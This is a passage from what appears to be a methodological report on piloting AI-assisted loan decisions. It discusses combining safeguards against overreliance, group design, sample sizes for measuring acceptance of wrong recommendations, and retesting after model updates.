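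If software can compute a target decision that is more accurate than both the person and the classifier, the bank could simply show that target as the recommendation. None of the six groups in the experiment saw the target, so we can't tell whether steering people with comments is better than showing them the target.

### Combining safeguards

Safeguards can interfere with one another. Showing the officer all the attributions can reveal a recommendation that the bank meant to withhold. If the bank asks for her own answer first and then shows a long two-sided explanation, she may run out of time or patience. Sun hypothesizes that people use evidence more when they don't also get an explanation. If so, evidence and explanations would be weaker together than separately.

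Researchers have tested some safeguards in pairs. In Benk and Miller's experiment, tools for exploring other interpretations didn't undo the recommendation's effect on people's standard of evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations worked better with sources than without them. *Why not both?* (2023) combined explanations with the model's uncertainty and found that people gained from the model's help mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident. This suggests showing the model's confidence after the officer has recorded her own, so that software can flag the files where the two differ.

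None of these experiments combined all three of Ajwani and colleagues' safeguards. A bank could combine them by giving the explainer the attributions, having it write a case for each answer, and revealing the score only after the officer decides. To learn which safeguard helps, the bank would need to vary them separately. With four groups, it could test every combination of showing or withholding the recommendation and presenting one side or both.

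### Designing the pilot

The bank should randomly assign officers to groups, because volunteers for a new tool may differ from their colleagues. One group should use the safeguard and another should see the current explanation. A third should see the recommendation without an explanation, so that the bank can measure what the explanation adds. A fourth should work without the system, so that the bank can measure how accurate officers are alone and how often they would have agreed with the recommendation anyway.

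The test files need known outcomes, and some must contain errors the system actually made, because errors invented for the test may be easier to spot. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so specialists could review a sample of their files, though these verdicts would be less certain.

For each display, the bank should report *a* and *b* separately so that it can recalculate the cost for any accuracy and any *k*. It should also record the time from opening a file to deciding, and the officer's confidence. *Why not both?* recommends recording confidence because it strongly affects how often people switch to the AI's answer, and leaving it out can distort the results.

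Most of Marusich and colleagues' experimental design is worth copying, including the random assignment and preregistered hypotheses. But the researchers told participants after each decision whether it was correct. Loan officers may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so a bank should withhold this feedback until the pilot ends.

If the bank has few officers, each one can use every display, in random order and with different files for each. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, planned a test like this in which 2,000 fact-checkers would each judge eight claims under each of several conditions. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in skill between people don't affect the comparison. But a habit learned with one display, such as looking for the opposing case, may carry over to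 the next.

### How many wrong recommendations the pilot needs

The number of wrong recommendations limits how much a pilot can reveal about *b*. To compare two groups with rates *b*₁ and *b*₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 · [b₁·(1 − b₁) + b₂·(1 − b₂)] / (b₁ − b₂)²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table's baseline is 58%, the share of wrong answers that people accepted with one-sided explanations.

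| Fall in wrong-advice acceptance | Wrong recommendations needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 58% to 53% | about 1,550 |
| From 58% to 48% | about 390 |
| From 58% to 38% | about 95 |

Palod and colleagues had about 100 per group, so they could reliably detect only differences of around 20 points. Marusich and colleagues had roughly 480 for each kind of explanation.

These numbers assume that every judgment is independent. An officer who trusts the system will tend to accept many of its errors, so ten judgments from her tell the bank less than one judgment from each of ten officers. If *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each officer judges and *r* is the correlation between her judgments, the bank should multiply the requirement by

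1 + (m − 1)·r

If each officer sees ten wrong recommendations and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Detecting a ten-point change would then take about 740 wrong recommendations, or 74 officers, per group.

A system that is right 90% of the time produces 390 wrong recommendations in about 3,900 files. The bank can shorten the pilot by including more errors. If half the files contain one, it needs only 780 files, but officers may notice and become more suspicious than in normal work. If a quarter contain one, it would need 1,560 files but would distort behavior less. The bank could also run one group at the normal error rate to see whether *a* and *b* change.

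### Satisfaction and stated trust

Officers may accept more wrong answers with the display they like best, so asking for their preferences is no substitute for testing, though it would be much easier. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones and 56.5% of reasoning traces, but the one-sided format also had the highest acceptance of wrong answers. DeepSeek V3 had written the one-sided explanations afterwards for answers by a different model, DeepSeek R1, so they could not have reported how R1 reached its answers, even if readers felt they understood it.

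People can also give low ratings to a safeguard that works, because the measures that best reduce overreliance often frustrate them, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes.

Stated trust has a different problem, which is that more trust is good only when people place it in correct recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* distinguishes trust from the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. An officer who rates their trust at 6 out of 7 may have learned when the system is reliable, or may accept everything it recommends. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two separately.

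Officers' opinions are still useful for finding practical problems. If they find a display tiresome, they may click through it after the pilot, and its measured benefit would disappear. Comments such as "I can't find the payslip" also show what to fix.

### Repeating the pilot after an update

A new version of the decision model can make the results out of date even if it is more accurate. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) cites research showing that the system that is most accurate alone doesn't necessarily produce the best results when paired with a person. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 94% by removing errors that officers used to catch. Fewer recommendations will be wrong, but officers will accept a larger share of the wrong ones, so *b* will rise even though the officers are just as careful as before. The cost calculation also changes, because the odds that the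 system is right rise from 9 to 1 to nearly 16 to 1.

The bank should also test each update to the explainer, since an update can change the wording and choice of reasons while every score stays the same. It should collect new errors each time, because the old ones may no longer occur and officers may remember them. Between updates, it could leave explanations out of a small random group of files to detect drift in acceptance.
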